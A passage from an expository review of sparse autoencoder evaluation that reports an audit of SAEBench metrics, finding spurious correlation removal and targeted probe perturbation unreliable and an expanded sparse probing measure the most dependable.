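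The other control kept the trained encoder but shuffled the atoms among the latents, so that a latent for French text might write the direction for medical terms. The RAVEL score fell to 0.290, while sparse probing (0.857) and automated interpretability (0.790) were almost unchanged. These last two measures depend only on when latents fire, so a high score on either is not evidence that the dictionary is right.

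Chanin's main audit covered six of SAEBench's measures, and put them through three tests:

1. Does the same SAE get the same score when the evaluation runs again with another random seed?
2. On SynthSAEBench, do SAEs that match the true features better get higher scores?
3. Do scores rise during training, and do they separate different SAEs by more than they fluctuate?

For each measure, the table gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that one evaluation of each can reliably detect, and the measure's rank correlation with MCC across the synthetic SAEs. The number of latents is how many the measure reads or deletes. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so the synthetic test doesn't apply to them.

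| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.004 | – |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | – |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | about 0.04 | −0.03 |

Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation failed. At its standard setting of ten latents, probe perturbation was unrelated to MCC and gave the public SAE an average score of 0.025, which is smaller than the difference it can reliably detect. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable at ten latents, but it ranked an SAE with the exact true features and codes below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and its correlation with MCC fell to −0.10 on a variant of the dataset. With 500 latents, both measures scored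 SAEs lower the longer they trained. Chanin recommends against using either.

The most reliable measure was a newer version of sparse probing with 113 classification tasks instead of five. It distinguished BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs, and k = 50 from k = 100, throughout training. Smaller differences were much harder to detect. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL and the new sparse probing with one latent and with five. On several measures, a different variant scored best for each seed.

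None of the other measures was as steady as squared reconstruction error. This may help explain why researchers kept using it to choose between designs, but Matching Pursuit shows that the wrong dictionary can have the lower error.

The synthetic part of the audit relies on SynthSAEBench, which Chanin also helped to create, so it isn't independent evidence about what real features look like. The other tests don't depend on what real features look like, because a score that declines as an SAE trains is suspect in any case.

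The failures weaken several comparisons described earlier. Matryoshka led SAEBench on five measures, including the two Chanin rejects. AbsTopK came first in 40 of 48 comparisons with TopK and JumpReLU, but 16 of those wins were on the same two measures. It still won 24 of the 32 comparisons on other measures.

The convenience view also loses some support, because Sarawatula and Klindt's evidence that whitening shrinks TopK's lead over ReLU came almost entirely from those two measures.
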